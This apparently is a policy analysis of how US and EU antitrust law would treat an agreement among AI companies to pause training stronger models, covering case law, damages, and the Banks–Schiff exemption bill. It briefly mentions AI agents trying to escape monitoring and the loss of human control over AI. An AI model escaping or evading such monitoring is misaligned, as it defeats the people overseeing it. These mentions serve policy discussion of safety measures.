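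A class action adds other difficulties. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court required a plaintiff's damages calculation to measure only the harm caused by the conduct at issue. An estimate of everything subscribers lost during the six months would fail this test if a chip shortage, or one company's decision to fix its own security, caused part of the delay. Subscribers also differ much more in how they value a better model than in what they lose from a $2 price rise.

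The exposure is still large despite these difficulties. Each member of an illegal agreement is liable for the whole group's damages, and federal law doesn't let a defendant that pays more than its share recover the excess from the others. The smallest of the four companies in the last row of the table could in principle have to pay the entire $2.79 billion. Even a company with a strong defence might settle to avoid a modest chance of having to pay that much.

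### Safety as a defence in American courts

If plaintiffs proved harm, the companies would want to argue that the pause made people safer. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its roughly 69,000 members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that would make bridges and buildings dangerous.

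The Supreme Court rejected this argument without asking whether it was true. In a passage Felstead quotes, it called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and judges may not reopen that decision one industry at a time. The justices acknowledged that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also hurt people, but they did not think this justified letting manufacturers restrict competition among themselves.

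The ruling limits what the companies gain from the innovation theory. The Court decided the case under the rule of reason, so defendants who escape per se treatment still can't argue that competition itself is too dangerous. The usual argument for a coordinated pause comes close to that claim. Altman and Brockman want shared limits so that competition doesn't leave cautious companies behind, and the engineers made much the same argument about careful members losing work to cheaper ones.

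The companies' best reply is that safety is part of quality. If an agreement gives buyers a safer and therefore better product, it benefits competition, and the rule of reason counts that benefit. *Professional Engineers* itself left room for ethical rules that regulate and promote competition.

Later cases partly support this reply. In *California Dental*, the Court took seriously the idea that advertising limits might help patients who could not judge a dentist's claims themselves. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), it accepted that private safety standards can help competition if experts set them on their merits and the procedure keeps out members who want to stifle rivals. Buyers of AI models can't easily test for hidden dangers either, so a trusted common standard might give them the confidence to buy more.

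But the argument is much stronger for a shared safety test than for a pause. With a test, a company that solves the problem first can release its model first, so the companies compete on safety. A fixed six-month pause makes that company wait for everyone else. A plaintiff could also ask why a company needed its rivals' agreement to offer something buyers wanted. If customers valued the extra safety, the company could have slowed down alone and advertised the result. The companies might answer that customers can't see the difference, but then publishing test results would be a less restrictive solution.

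The quality argument also omits the largest benefit that supporters claim for a pause, protecting people who never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause triggered by dangerous test results, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. That is a good moral reason for charity, but it has a weakness as a legal argument, because American courts ask about consumers in the relevant market, and the engineers also claimed a benefit to everyone else.

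A judge faced with strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe might look for a way around the precedent. But the companies would have to sign the agreement before knowing whether a judge would do so.

### Why the joint research statute doesn't cover a pause

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research in the United States. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because it worried that the threat of antitrust suits was deterring American companies from doing research together. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. In the first row of the damages table, that limit would reduce what the companies owe from $630 million to $210 million.

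Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the law covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. But he notes that the law excludes agreements to restrict output. It also excludes agreements that restrict a member's participation in other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to prevent misappropriation of the venture's results or a partner's confidential information.

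This exclusion follows from the law's purpose. Congress wanted joint research to add to the research that companies did separately. If partners could also promise to stop their own projects, they could use a joint laboratory to reduce total research while being protected from treble damages. The carmakers' smog agreement had shown how shared research could coexist with an understanding that no company would get ahead.

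If the four AI companies set up a joint laboratory to study how to monitor models, the statute could protect the laboratory. A promise not to train stronger models in the meantime would fall outside the statute, because it doesn't protect anyone's secrets. Ordinary antitrust law, including treble damages, would then apply to the promise, though falling outside the statute wouldn't by itself make it illegal.

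A promise in OpenAI's charter would raise this problem. OpenAI says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead observes that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it. The assistance might qualify as joint research, but an agreement to end OpenAI's competing research probably would not.

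Felstead suggests that Congress amend the law to allow output restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review. The amendment would also have to cover limits on members' own research, or it would not cover a training pause. Even then, the law might work poorly in an emergency. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the notification procedure is generally unavailable for AI security research because the research often moves too fast for formal contracts.

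### Two European defences

European companies have a clearer way to argue that an agreement's benefits outweigh its harms. Even a restriction by object can be lawful if it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3), as the washing-machine agreement did. The companies would have to prove that a pause meets all four.

The companies would first have to show a concrete gain, such as engineers using the six months to finish a monitoring system that detects an agent trying to escape. A general claim that the world needs more time would be too vague. They would also have to show that the pause was indispensable. Altman and Brockman's remark that OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position would be useful evidence because it helps explain why one company might not stop alone. The Commission could still ask why the companies froze all stronger models instead of only those that failed a test.

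The agreement must also leave competition in place. The washing-machine makers had more than 90% of the market, but their agreement met this condition partly because they still competed on price, brand and features. The AI companies would also still compete on price, but capability matters more to buyers of AI models than energy grade mattered to most washing-machine buyers.

The requirement that buyers receive a fair share of the benefits may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a pause costs each of 20 million European subscribers €21 in lost improvements, or €420 million in total. Suppose it also lowers the chance of an accident that would cost the EU's 450 million people €100 billion, or about €222 each.

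| Whose benefits count | Cost to cover | Cost of the accident | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the EU | €420 million | €100 billion | 0.42 percentage points |
| Subscribers only | €21 each | €222 each | 9.5 percentage points |

In the washing-machine decision, the Commission remarked that benefits to society could be enough on their own, which points towards the first row. Its stricter 2023 guidelines require the second. The pause could therefore be worth far more to Europe than it costs and still fail under the guidelines. It would pass more easily if the feared accident were much worse. For a €1 trillion accident, subscribers would need the probability to fall by only about 0.95 percentage points.

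Nobody can currently measure the chance of such an accident to within a percentage point. The difficulty of measuring what might have happened hurts the plaintiffs in an American suit over a pause, but under Article 101(3) it hurts the companies, because they have the burden of proof.

The EU's Court of Justice has developed a separate defence for rules that pursue a legitimate aim. *Wouters* (2002) concerned the Dutch bar's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The Court accepted that the ban could limit production and technical development under the same clause that the Commission later used against the German carmakers. But it found no infringement, because the bar could reasonably think the ban necessary to keep lawyers independent and loyal to their clients. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied the same approach to anti-doping rules in sport.

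The *Wouters* defence might not cover a pause, even though preventing disasters is at least as legitimate an aim as keeping lawyers independent. The Court limited the defence in *European Superleague Company* (2023), which arose after twelve football clubs planned a breakaway competition and FIFA and UEFA threatened to punish clubs and players who took part. The Court held that rules requiring prior approval for new competitions restrict competition by object if they lack transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It also held that the *Wouters* defence is not available for restrictions by object, which can be justified only under Article 101(3).

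Classifying the agreement as a restriction by object therefore relieves the Commission of proving effects and prevents the companies from relying on a public aim without showing that buyers got a fair share. If the Commission failed to establish a restriction by object and had to prove effects, the companies could argue both the public-aim defence and the defence that requires a fair share for buyers.

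Four companies that agree privately to pause might still struggle to rely on *Wouters*, because the leading cases involved bodies that made rules for a whole profession or sport. A standards body open to all AI developers, with published criteria for starting and ending a pause, would resemble those bodies more closely. *Superleague* gives such a body another reason to publish its criteria, since the football rules were struck down partly because they gave unchecked discretion over who may compete.

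### What American officials have signalled

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. According to Just Security, several groups that commented, including RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked for advice on AI security.

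Ferguson has been much less receptive to an exemption. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. He argued that new rules would keep out challengers, while the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. This is consistent with his earlier dissent, because guidance explains the law and an exemption changes it.

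The administration took a similar position in October. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The phrase "moat-digging" suggests that officials saw the request mainly as an attempt to protect the companies' market positions.

In March, Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, said that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI because the market was already competitive. His evidence was that every week one company's model leapfrogs another's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A pause would stop the leapfrogging and remove his reason for leaving the industry alone, so his argument could also support intervention.

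The administration is friendlier to cooperation against foreign rivals. In April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another developer's model. But lawyers are cautious even about this kind of cooperation. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. If companies hesitate to discuss a threat the government wants them to fight, they are unlikely to sign a pause that officials have criticised.

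These remarks do not determine how a court would rule. An official who dislikes exemptions may still decide not to sue, and an official's promise not to sue would not prevent subscribers, state attorneys general or the next administration from suing.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

Legislation could offer more protection. On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would exempt some agreements to slow AI from the antitrust laws. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. But the bill itself, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is much broader and covers agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of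 AI.

The agreement must be meant to reduce one of six kinds of risk. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers. A training pause of the kind Amodei has discussed could plausibly qualify.

The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before the pause began and describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce that risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement serving other purposes. Evidence of another motive, such as an email celebrating lower spending on chips, could therefore endanger the whole exemption.

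A company could still face a lawsuit. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to raise and prove it, often after handing over internal documents. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a sincere pause by showing that the pause would probably increase the covered risks overall. It might use evidence such as Kaplan's argument that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards riskier reinforcement learning.

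The bill's list of things it does not permit, such as price fixing and dividing up markets, oddly applies to the section on sharing information but not to the section on agreed delays. The requirement that a delay have safety as its only purpose should stop most abuses, since fixing prices does not make a model safer, but a court would have to work this out from the purpose test. The notices would also be secret, so subscribers might not learn what the companies had told the government until they sued.

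An earlier version from June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), was stricter. It required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. It protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas the July bill expressly protects the agreement itself. It also withheld the exemption if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition, while under the July bill the Justice Department has to make its case to a judge.

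*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. The separate Banks and Schiff bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the last step recorded in PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Even if the bill became law, it would give no protection in Europe.

### Disagreement over an exemption

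The strongest case for the bill is that official guidance can't stop private lawsuits. An article in Just Security draws a comparison with cybersecurity, where the agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about threats. Companies stayed nervous, and Congress passed an exemption in 2015. The comparison fits sharing information about attacks better than it fits a pause, because the 2015 law did not let companies agree to hold back their products. The article comes from people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

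Most of the antitrust specialists who answered an anonymous survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One warned of a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, guidance could explain how to run a lawful safety test but could not make a pause that harms competition lawful. That is an argument for legislation, though this respondent did not accept it. A few saw no need for an exemption or guidance, while one thought explicit coordination needed one or the other to avoid a slippery slope.

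*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse". The suspicion is understandable, since an exemption would be very valuable to companies that want to spend less on training. But a company with bad motives would have even more reason to prefer a secret agreement to one it must explain to prosecutors in advance.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The process often takes months, and the letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

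States might offer another route. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that a state can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not override a state's own decision to replace competition with regulation. This protects private companies only if the state clearly adopts such a policy and actively supervises their conduct. If California authorised four companies to pause, its officials would have to review the terms and be able to reject them, which would require expertise that few state agencies have.

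A legal duty to stop would be simpler than any exemption. Felstead notes that if Congress required developers to halt training when a model crossed a danger threshold, each company would be obeying the law and would not need a promise from its rivals. European competition law likewise does not apply to conduct that legislation requires. A government could also apply the rule to the fifth developer, which an agreement among the other four could not bind.
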